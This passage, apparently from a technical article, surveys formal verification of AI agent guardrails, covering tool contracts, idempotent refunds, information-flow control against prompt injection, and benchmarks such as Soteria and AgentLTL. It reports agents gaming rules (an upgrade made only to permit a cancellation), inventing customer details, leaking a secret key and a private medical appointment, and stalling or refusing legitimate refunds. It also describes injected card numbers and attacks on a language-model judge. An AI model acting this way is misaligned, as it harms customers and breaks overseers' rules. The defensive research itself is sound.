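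AWS's public claims are broader. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports that the company's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in a keynote that agents under Greenlight never break their specified rules. Shawn Bice, the Amazon vice president who presented the service to the press, was more careful. According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, he calls the result a mathematical proof if the solver finds no path that breaks a rule, but one that holds only for the rules and the system that the customer has modelled. If the solver does find such a path, Greenlight displays it as a counterexample. The early users that Help Net Security lists, including Delta Air Lines, describe plans but no results yet.

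### When the judge is a language model

Google's semantic governance policies instead use a language model at the gate to judge what the agent proposes. The advantage is that a language model can at least try to apply instructions that no Lean or Cedar rule can express. An analyst quoted by CBINEWS points out that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but that an instruction such as "use good judgement with upset customers" needs interpretation.

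But the judge is also a neural network, so a proof about the whole system would need a premise about the judge's answers, and that premise would be as hard to prove from the weights as anything else about a language model. An attacker can also try to influence the judge, because the calls it reads may contain text the attacker wrote. Greenlight uses a language model too, but only to draft rules, which people can inspect before the agent runs.

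Sankar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how such judges perform. On τ²-Bench, they compared LeanGuard with ToolSafe, which uses a trained guard model to check each call. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0% of runs without a gate and in 1.6% with ToolSafe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison favours LeanGuard because it counts violations of LeanGuard's own rules, and it is not direct evidence about Google's product.

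A company can use both kinds of gate without losing the proof if the language-model judge can only add denials. Every call that reaches a tool has then passed the verified gate. The judge might mistakenly block a legitimate refund or fail to stop a tactless one, but it can't approve a refund to a card that the verified rules exclude.

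## What has to be proved about the tools

A gate controls which calls reach the tools, but what happens after that depends on the tools. The tool premise of the carry-over rule is that the model includes every result a permitted action can actually have. For the refund agent, this is mostly a claim about a payment service that another company probably wrote and runs.

### Contracts and how they combine

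A tool contract consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition A(s, x) must hold when a call with arguments x starts in state s. If it does, the postcondition G(s, x, r, s′) holds when the tool returns the reply r and leaves the world in state s′. The contract therefore determines most of M(s, a), the set of states that can follow action a in state s. This set contains every s′ that the postcondition allows, adjusted for whatever the customer or the bank may do in the meantime. If the precondition fails, the contract guarantees nothing, so M(s, a) must contain every state, including Breach.

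A refund of order n might use three tools.

| Tool | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Order n exists | The reply names the card c that paid for order n |
| Ask for confirmation | Card c paid for order n | If the reply is yes, an unused confirmation covers this refund |
| Refund | Card c paid for order n, and an unused confirmation covers this refund | Either the service has made one payment to c and the confirmation is used up, or the reply is "declined" and no money has moved |

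Contracts combine when the guarantees of earlier calls imply the precondition of the next. The lookup supplies the card, the confirmation screen supplies the customer's consent, and the refund needs both. If the customer says no, the refund's precondition is not met, so the agent is not allowed to issue the refund.

A guarantee must also stay true until a later call needs it. The card used to pay for an order doesn't change, so the agent can look it up hours in advance. But a customer can withdraw a confirmation at any time, so a check made five minutes before the payment isn't enough. Something has to check the confirmation again at the moment of payment, or the shop has to make it binding for a fixed period.

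### A refund that goes out twice

The refund contract in the table covers only calls that end with a reply. If the service pays but its reply gets lost, the agent's record still reads Confirmed, so the agent may send the request again and the service pays a second time. Both calls pass the gate, and the service satisfies a contract of "one payment per call".

The agent can't solve this alone, because a timeout doesn't show whether the money has moved. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, but the customer may get nothing if it doesn't. The reservation that LeanGuard records before each call prevents the second payment but leaves the order unresolved.

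The usual repair is to give every refund a single-use request identifier k. When a request arrives, the service looks for k among its stored results. If it finds k, it returns the stored result and pays nothing. Otherwise, it processes the refund and stores the result under k.

| Event | Total payments without an identifier | Total payments with an identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the refund request | 0 | 0 |
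| The service pays, and its reply gets lost | 1 | 1 |
| The agent times out | 1 | 1 |
| The agent sends the request again | 2 | 1 |

Let N(k) be the number of payments made under identifier k. The new contract is that N(k) never exceeds 1. The proof uses another invariant, that N(k) is 1 if the stored result for k is "paid" and 0 otherwise. A request whose identifier is already stored changes nothing. If the identifier is new, N(k) is 0 and the request can raise it only to 1. The bound therefore holds however many copies of a request arrive, whether the agent, the gate or some network software sent them.

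This proof depends on several details:

- The program around the model must create the identifier and reuse it until a definite answer arrives. If the model made up a new identifier for the second attempt, the service would see a new refund. After a definite "declined", a new identifier is safe.
- The service must make the payment and store the result as one indivisible step. If it crashes after paying but before storing, the next copy causes a second payment. Two copies that arrive at the same moment could also both find nothing stored.
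- The service must keep each identifier for as long as a copy could still arrive, and reject one that comes back with a different card or amount.

The service then sends a bank a request to move the money, and that request can also time out. The bank's contract therefore has to include the same guarantee, and the service has to pass the identifier on to the bank.

The refund agent's table of states needs a fifth state, Pending, for when the agent has sent a refund request but received no answer. Pending is safe because at most one confirmed payment exists. The agent may then resend the same request or do nothing, and the possible next states are Refunded, Confirmed and Pending. The customer can no longer withdraw, since the money may already have moved.

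Failures halfway through a longer task cause a similar problem. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a gate may block the fourth call of a sequence after the first three have changed something. It suggests treating all the calls from one user request as a transaction, so that either every change takes effect or none does. This is practical for files, which a program can restore, but a shop may be unable to recall a payment.

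### Proving the code of a tool

The contract with identifiers is only useful if the service's code meets it. Proving this used to be too expensive for ordinary software. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Language models have since greatly reduced the human effort. The Anthropic and Theorem project on 123 open-source libraries started from existing tests (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that fuzzes software, meaning it feeds in large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Claude turned each fuzzing test into a formal statement and proved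 that the program doesn't crash on any input of up to 64 MB.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof for the prover Rocq, or some 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. The proofs cover compiled RISC-V machine code, so they don't assume that a compiler worked correctly. Nobody has to read them, because Rocq checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this kind of checking makes proofs suitable for language models, because if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

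The comparison with seL4 is not quite fair because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the library proofs mostly show the absence of crashes and memory errors. A payment service could be proved free of those faults and still pay every refund twice.

The double refund is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. The researchers tested how many of 21 old logic bugs in four open-source projects Claude Mythos 5 could rediscover. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that, with only the source code, the model found 11 by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting an informal correctness proof. When it also had the rule that each bug broke, it found 20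 by review and 21 by attempting a proof. Fuzzing with the model's help found none without the rule and one with it.

The rules may have helped partly by pointing to the right place, and recent Claude models had memorized most of the older bugs in training. Still, the size of the difference suggests that a rule like "at most one payment per identifier" is worth writing down even if nobody proves it, because a reviewer then knows what to look for.

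Some machine-written proofs already show more than the absence of crashes. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression format zlib meets the published standard, OpenNET reports. In November 2026, Google DeepMind completed a proof that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the proof has about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million for the link to the machine code. The agents that wrote the proof flagged one percent of the codebase for human review.

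Such a proof guarantees only what its theorem states. The blog kirancodes quotes a main theorem about another verified zlib implementation, which says that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. This is a clear contract, with the size limit as its precondition. But the theorem covers only files that the verified compressor produced. It would still be true if the decompressor failed on a file that another program produced or an attacker built by hand.

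The specification can also differ from what it describes. In the same Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard implementation. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850, all of them known edge cases according to OpenNET.

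A proof for the payment service would be harder than most of these. The double refund comes from lost messages, crashes and simultaneous requests, and the library proofs cover only single-threaded programs. A proof of "at most one payment per identifier" would have to model the network and the bank as well as the service's own code. Nothing in principle prevents this, and the part of the service that stores identifiers could be quite small. But somebody has to write the specification before a model can prove anything. Metz makes this point in *Cyber Defence* about the companies now selling verification.

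### Tools whose descriptions are wrong

Most tools have no formal contract. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard with thousands of servers. MCP lets a developer publish a tool with a short description in English. The model chooses tools by these descriptions, which can be out of date, vague or misleading.

Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool with the description "writes content to file at path". It does write the file, but it also reports the tool's name and the size of the content to an outside metrics service. This may not matter for an open-source project, but it could leak information about a company's private code. A gate that relied on the description would have no basis for blocking the call.

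They propose to derive a description from the code instead. The method works as follows:

1. A program analyses the tool's source code and finds every route from an argument to an effect, such as a file write or a network request. The resulting summary, called a synopsis, would show that the content of a file can reach the network.
2. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that takes limits for the current call, such as "write only inside the workspace folder".
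3. A second analysis checks that every effect goes through a sandbox and that the tool's code never alters the limits.
4. Before each call, software on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy, and either blocks the call or sends it with suitable limits.

The sandboxes are necessary because the code alone doesn't determine where a file will be written. The path is supplied in the call, so the analysis has to assume it could be anything, and a strict policy would then block every write.

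The researchers tested a prototype on an MCP server written in Rust. They recorded three sessions between a developer and a Claude model, each in a harmless and a harmful version, and replayed them under four kinds of protection.

| Protection | Harmless sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
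| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is a demonstration on six cases the researchers designed, and it assumes that a correct policy already exists for every call. A sound analysis is also harder to build for Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers use.

More importantly for the refund agent, a synopsis lists only kinds of effect. It would show that the refund tool sends data to the bank, which is expected, but not whether it makes one payment or two. The prototype limits web access by domain name, and a payment company may well use the same domain for looking up a refund and issuing one. The method can therefore expose a tool that has an unexpected kind of effect, but ruling out errors in the expected effect still requires a proof of the code.

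### Tools that change, and tools that can do anything

An analysis of a tool's code does not apply if the server later runs different code. For a tool on the user's own computer, the agent's software can compare the program's hash with the hash of the version somebody checked, as Vehicle does for a network file. For a remote tool, Adam and colleagues would rely on remote attestation, in which special hardware in the server certifies which program the server is running. Their prototype does not yet include this step, and their design assumes that nobody tampers with the server's operating system.

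Attestation identifies the program but not everything that affects its behaviour. If someone edits a configuration file or a database, the same program will act differently. When a provider offers no attestation, as is likely with a bank, the contract is just a promise. The shop can detect a double refund by comparing its own records with the bank's statements each day, but only after the customer has the money.

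General tools are also difficult because they have so many possible results. A refund tool has only a few, but an accurate contract for an unrestricted shell would put nearly every state into M(s, a), including Breach, so the condition on the model would fail. Code analysis doesn't help much because it stops where the tool calls a shell, a database or a web service.

A sandbox can supply the missing contract. The prototype runs each shell command in a temporary copy of the file system, checks all the changes when the command ends, and sends network traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains. The sandbox then provides the postcondition that no file outside the permitted folders has changed, whatever the command was. This may be enough for an agent that edits code.

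The guarantee is much weaker for a browser, because reading a social-media post and publishing one can involve the same domain. A shop that wants to prove anything about payments would do better to give its agent a narrow refund tool than a browser logged in to the shop's bank account.

### Harmless tools in harmful combinations

Even if every tool's contract is accurate, a sequence of calls can cause harm that no single tool causes. Adam and colleagues saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025. A developer asks the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The copying and publishing tools both do what their contracts require, but the file contains a secret key for a cloud service, so the key becomes public.

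Neither contract mentions secrecy, because whether a file is secret isn't a property of either tool. The rule the agent broke is about the path the data took, and checking such a rule requires labels that stay attached to the data as it moves.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose attaching labels to MCP tools and their outputs. Their example is a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing events and sending email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why, naming the appointment.

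To find such problems in advance, they adapt a method from aviation safety called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The designers list the people whom the agent affects and what each of them values, and then turn each value into a possible loss. For example, the user values privacy, and the loss is a leak of private information. The designers work out what system behaviour could cause the loss and write a requirement against it. Finally, they express the requirement as a formal rule, which in this case is that every email must exclude data that is private to its recipient. Another formal rule requires the same agent to email every participant directly after each change to an event.

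Enforcing these rules requires at least three labels. The first gives a tool's capabilities, such as "read-only" or "writes to the outside". The second marks data as confidential or public, and the third marks a tool's output as verified or untrusted. A gate can then block confidential data from reaching a tool that writes to the outside, and ask the user only when a label is "unsure". If it asked about every call, people would soon learn to approve calls without reading them.

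Doshi and colleagues checked the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems, with an analyser that searches all possible runs up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a run in which private data reached an outside email. With them, it found none, and useful runs such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying the participants remained possible. The search does not cover runs longer than the limit, and the researchers had modelled the gate but not yet built it.

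The scheme also depends on correct labels. If the developer of the file-writing tool labelled it "writes local files only", the gate would let private code through to the metrics service. Doshi and colleagues consider labels probably trustworthy for a company's own tools, and suggest trusted vendors or certification for the rest. The synopsis that Adam and colleagues compute is a better basis for the capability labels because it comes from the code. It can't supply the confidentiality labels, because analyzing a calendar program can't reveal which appointments are confidential.

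### Keeping untrusted data out of sensitive arguments

Labels also help against prompt injection, where a tool works correctly but returns text that an attacker planted. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). It divides the work among three components, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it with temporal logic. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted material, such as emails, but can't call tools. The interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

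Planted text therefore can't add a step to the plan. It can still change a value that the plan uses, such as the address to which the agent sends a file. To prevent this, the interpreter records two things about every value: its sources, meaning where it came from, and its readers, meaning who may see it. Under the usual rule for such labels, a value z computed from x and y gets

Sources(z) = Sources(x) ∪ Sources(y)

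Readers(z) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y).

Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". It can therefore block a call in which data from an untrusted source determines a sensitive argument.

An order note might contain a line that gives a new card number. If the plan extracts that number and passes it to the refund tool, the number's sources include the note, so the policy denies the call. This happens however convincing the note is, because the interpreter doesn't process the note's meaning.

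The tablet case is harder because the customer asked for the wrong card. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so a policy that excludes only untrusted sources would allow the Mastercard. A stricter policy that accepts a card only from the payment record would block it.

Tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, support the approach. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks and performs comparably on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest, and CaMeL's security as much better than that of simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's instructions after it.

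Information-flow control also reduces what the contracts have to guarantee. A web-search tool may return anything, as long as its output can't reach a sensitive argument. The order database still needs a full contract because the agent gets the card details from it. The payment service needs one too, because information-flow control can't stop the double refund when both requests come from trusted sources.

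The separation is hardest to maintain when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds. Adam and colleagues mention the request "read my emails and perform the TODOs". Here the emails are supposed to determine the agent's actions, so a rule that forbids this makes the agent useless for the task. Because anyone can send an email, allowing it safely means tracking who wrote each instruction and what that person is authorized to request.

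## From safe single calls to safe and finished tasks

A customer with a valid claim wants the agent to pay the refund, not just to avoid paying the wrong card. The gates and contracts described so far rule out forbidden results, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that nothing forbidden ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something wanted eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference precise for executions, which they treat as infinite sequences of states:

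- For a safety property, every execution that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put things right.
- For a liveness property, every finite beginning still has some continuation that satisfies it.

"No money goes to another card" is a safety property, because a single wrong payment permanently violates it. "Every confirmed refund is eventually paid" is a liveness property, because the payment may still come no matter how long the customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

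Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that can't keep falling forever, such as the number of steps left, which is two in state Open, one in Confirmed and zero in Refunded. The liveness proof has to show that this number keeps falling until it reaches zero. But the refund agent's table allows the agent to do nothing in any safe state, so the number may never fall. Doing nothing gives the gate a safe fallback, but allowing it in every safe state prevents a proof that the refund gets paid.

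Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor which only watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor never breaks a safety property by forbidding more executions, even if it forbids them all. A deadline such as "within five days" turns the payment rule into a safety property, but stopping the agent on the fifth day still doesn't pay the customer.

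*Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls a verifier that refuses everything "trivially safe but useless". The paper therefore measures safety separately from applicability, the share of actions that are both correct and admitted by the verifier.

### Safe success rate

For whole tasks, Dantas and colleagues combine both requirements in one number:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly and within the rules) / (all tasks attempted)

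A gate that denies everything scores zero, but an agent without a gate can score well while breaking the rules. In one airline task that *Soteria* describes, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The agent received full credit on the benchmark, although the rules don't permit this workaround.

### The evidence for a "verifier tax"

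Dantas and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for a gap between blocking unsafe actions and finishing tasks safely. In their τ-bench experiment, a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly in most settings. They conclude that enforcement lowers the safe success rate, because a blocked agent looks for another unsafe route.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), supports a weaker conclusion. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, with three runs of each. In the baseline, the model called tools directly. In the main comparison, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier with the rules in its prompt, so the verifier was a language model, not a proved program. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went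 through anyway, although this was rare.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, with verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

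The verifier didn't make these agents safe. Safe success was close to zero without it, and adding it didn't lower safe success in any of the four settings.

Sah and colleagues attribute most violations to invented identifiers. In one retail run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent made up the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted the lookup. That run had no verifier, so the agent did not invent the details in response to a block. In retail runs with GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier caught 94% of non-compliant proposals, yet nearly every successful run still contained a violation. The verifier and the later audit probably counted different things as violations.

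Sah and colleagues also blame poor recovery after a block. However, runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither, so most failures seem to come from weak agents. The "tax" in the study's title is the extra computation used by agents with a planner and verifier, which needed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence "very low", the lowest of four grades, because it comes from one study on one benchmark and lacks confidence intervals for the main figures. The grade means the true figures are likely to differ substantially from those reported. Dantas and colleagues also mention two other benchmarks with a similar gap between finishing tasks and following rules. Neither is a replication of the experiment, and on one of them an agent designed for safety closes much of the gap.

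### When a gate helps and when it hurts

In some settings, a gate increases the number of finished tasks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four short deterministic checks to the airline tasks of τ²-Bench. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that experiment.

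The airline tools carry out any well-formed call, so a forbidden cancellation goes through and leaves the database in the wrong final state. Blocking the call gives the agent another chance. The retail tools already reject many forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, adding a set of gates lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The checks also varied greatly in quality. One tested whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Another tested baggage changes, and only 2 of its 42 blocks were correct.

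Other gates have had little effect on success. With LeanGuard's feedback, agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without a gate. *Sapien* (2026), which generates a policy for each task, reports 43 successes in 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Most of the failures its policies cause occur when the generator makes wrong assumptions about data it hasn't seen.

Gates can still prevent agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates, found no general loss on the airline tasks. But on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, its gate reduced success on ordinary tasks by up to 76 percentage points where legitimate work has the same structure as the attack, because the gate can't block one without blocking the other.

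### Rules over whole sequences

Whether an agent has finished a task depends on the whole sequence of its actions. Engineers often write rules about sequences in linear temporal logic, which originally described infinite executions. An agent's task ends, so a version for finite traces fits better. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study this version. A trace here is the list of events in one run. G means "at every step from now on", and F means "now or at some later step". One rule for the refund agent is

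G(confirmed → F(refunded ∨ withdrawn)).

In words, after every confirmation, either the refund goes out or the customer withdraws.

| Trace | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, declined by the bank, refunded | True |
| Confirmed, withdrawn | True |
| Confirmed, question to the customer, end | False |
| Question to the customer, end | True |

The third trace breaks the rule, but nobody can tell until the trace ends. A gate has no reason to block the question, because a refund could still follow it. A program can check the rule at the end and refuse to close the task, but that can't make the refund happen.

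The fourth trace satisfies the rule because the customer never confirmed anything. An agent that never asks for confirmation would therefore pass every time. A stronger rule could start from the customer's request:

G(requested → F(refunded ∨ withdrawn ∨ refused)).

But an agent that refuses every request satisfies this one. Excluding unjustified refusals means stating formally which requests deserve a refund.

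### Soteria: a verified plan and a way to recover

*Soteria*, from researchers at Princeton University and the company Snowflake, adds a plan to the gate so that a blocked agent has somewhere to go. It works in four stages:

1. A language model drafts tool contracts and rules from the written policy, and a person checks them.
2. For each request, a model writes a plan as a graph. Each step makes at most one tool call and has a condition that determines when the agent may take it.
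3. The verifier Dafny checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path obeys the rules. If a check fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.
4. During the run, a monitor checks each call against the rules and the calls made so far. If it blocks one, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan.

In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight looks up the reservation, checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels. Dafny rejects the plan because the rules also require a check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The planner can then add the check before the agent changes anything.

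The plan can also require steps later in the task. For instance, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate that examines single calls can't enforce this, but Dafny can check that every path to successful completion includes the read. The monitor checks for missing steps when the task ends.

If no plan passes every check, the agent uses the best partly verified plan, and the monitor still blocks forbidden calls. By default, the agent may depart from the plan as long as it obeys the rules.

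The developers tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. The table shows safe success rates with no guardrail and with Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% → 62.0% | 34.2% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
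| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria's runs contained no violations because the monitor enforces the same rules that the developers used for scoring. The developers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rules may fit these tasks better than they would fit new tasks.

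Verifying the plan accounted for only a small part of the improvement. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the safe success rate was 44% with an unverified plan. Verification raised this to 46%, reusable sub-plans to 50%, and the monitor to 60%. With Gemini 3 Flash, verification added nothing, and the monitor raised the rate from 38% to 62%.

Soteria's advantage over an ordinary monitor is also uncertain. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a monitor without a verified plan, averaged 48.0%. The confidence intervals overlap.

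On Toolathlon, Soteria raised Opus's safe completions but lowered its total completions, counting those with violations, from 30.2% to 18.6% of tasks. It also raised the cost of an Opus airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because the planner writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

None of the three checks on a plan proves that the task will succeed. A plan "never gets stuck" if it always reaches a final state, but final states include halting because the agent can't proceed safely. A plan that goes straight to such a state would pass all three checks.

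### AgentLTL: measuring, enforcing and training

Another approach is to make the model itself better at following procedures. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use the same temporal rules to score finished runs, to block calls and to train models. The compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

The benchmark has 12 kinds of workflow, such as processing every item in a list or choosing a branch based on an earlier result. The tools perform simple arithmetic, and a correct run takes 2 to 50 calls. Seven models ran the workflows under three conditions, including "block and warn", which stops a forbidden call once but allows it if the agent repeats it, and "soft block", which ends the run after repeated violations of one rule.

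| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block | Correct answers, no enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% |
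| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. Ending runs reduced compliance for three, because an agent that stops early can't carry out the steps that the rules still require. In real use, stopping halfway through a transaction could itself cause harm.

Compliance and correctness often differ. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but scored only 0.735 on compliance, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored higher on compliance but answered fewer than half as many tasks correctly.

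Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. Compliance made up half of the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference run. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of workflow excluded from training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. Training can teach a procedure that carries over to new tasks, but it gives no guarantee, and one kind of workflow with nested loops stayed at 0%.

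A separate test on questions about code shows why a rule can reward inaction. The rule required every name and number in an answer to appear in some tool output. When the researchers told models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more runs satisfied the rule, but most of the additional ones were refusals, which contain no names to check.

### What the model has to contribute

A model can fail to finish a task without proposing a forbidden action. In one retail task from the Soteria experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guardrail made 11 lookups, found the right customer, order and product, and then transferred the customer to a person instead of making the exchange. Without a guardrail, it made the expected kind of change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required changing a record, compared with all of them with Soteria's plans.

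To finish a task, the model has to work out what the customer wants, choose a useful action from the permitted ones, and find another way to proceed when the gate blocks it. In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues tested, the same gate repeatedly and correctly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts.

A proof about the gate can't guarantee these abilities because it holds for every possible model, including one that always proposes "do nothing". With that model no refund ever goes out, so the proof can't imply that the task gets done.

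Proving completion requires a premise about the particular model. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the model proposes the outstanding refund with a probability of at least p on each turn, and that the gate and the bank accept it. Then the probability that the refund is still unpaid after n turns is at most

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5, ten turns bring this below 0.1%. But p must hold after every possible history, including one in which the gate has just denied a call. Proving that from the weights involves the same difficulty as proving the network premise.

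Designers can instead give the model less to do. Once the customer has confirmed on a trusted screen, an ordinary program could issue the refund without waiting for the model to propose it. Engineers could then prove that every confirmed refund gets paid, provided the bank eventually accepts the payment and the customer doesn't cancel the request first. The model would still have to recognise that a customer is asking for a refund and identify the order.

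## Where the rules and the model of the world come from

Every proof about the refund agent starts from a table that somebody wrote, and shows only that the table's entries are consistent with each other. If that person had written "a card in the customer's name" instead of "the original card", the proof would still succeed, but in the tablet case a verified gate would send the $989.70 to the customer's Mastercard instead of the gift card.

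A wrong model of the world has a similar effect. If the table leaves out the possibility that the payment service's reply gets lost, the proof holds only if replies always arrive, and the real shop may still pay twice. The proof doesn't establish that the specification and the model are correct, so they need separate evidence.

### Translating sentences into formulas

Companies write their rules in plain language, and language models increasingly translate them into logic. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field, because most of the translations were wrong on a planning benchmark from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o without extra training got 24.8% right, and the best model fine-tuned on the task got 34.2%.

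The Planetarium benchmark uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a task consists of two files. The domain file gives each action's preconditions and effects, much like a set of tool contracts. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The model being tested receives the domain file and has to write the problem file from an English description. All the tasks belong to three toy worlds, one of which involves stacking blocks.

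Two problem files can look different and still describe the same task. To compare them, Zuo and colleagues turn the starting state and the goal in each file into graphs, with a node for every object and every fact. They add to each goal graph every fact that the stated goal implies, then look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two files' graphs identical. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% described a solvable task, but only 24.8% described the right one. In roughly 70% of cases, a planner could have found a valid plan for the wrong task.

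*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do far better, testing each on about 60 Planetarium problems. These models could revise a file up to twice after automatic checks. None of the models in the table saw a worked example first.

| Model | A planner finds a plan | The file describes the right task |
|---|---|---|
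| GPT-4o, in the 2024 study | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

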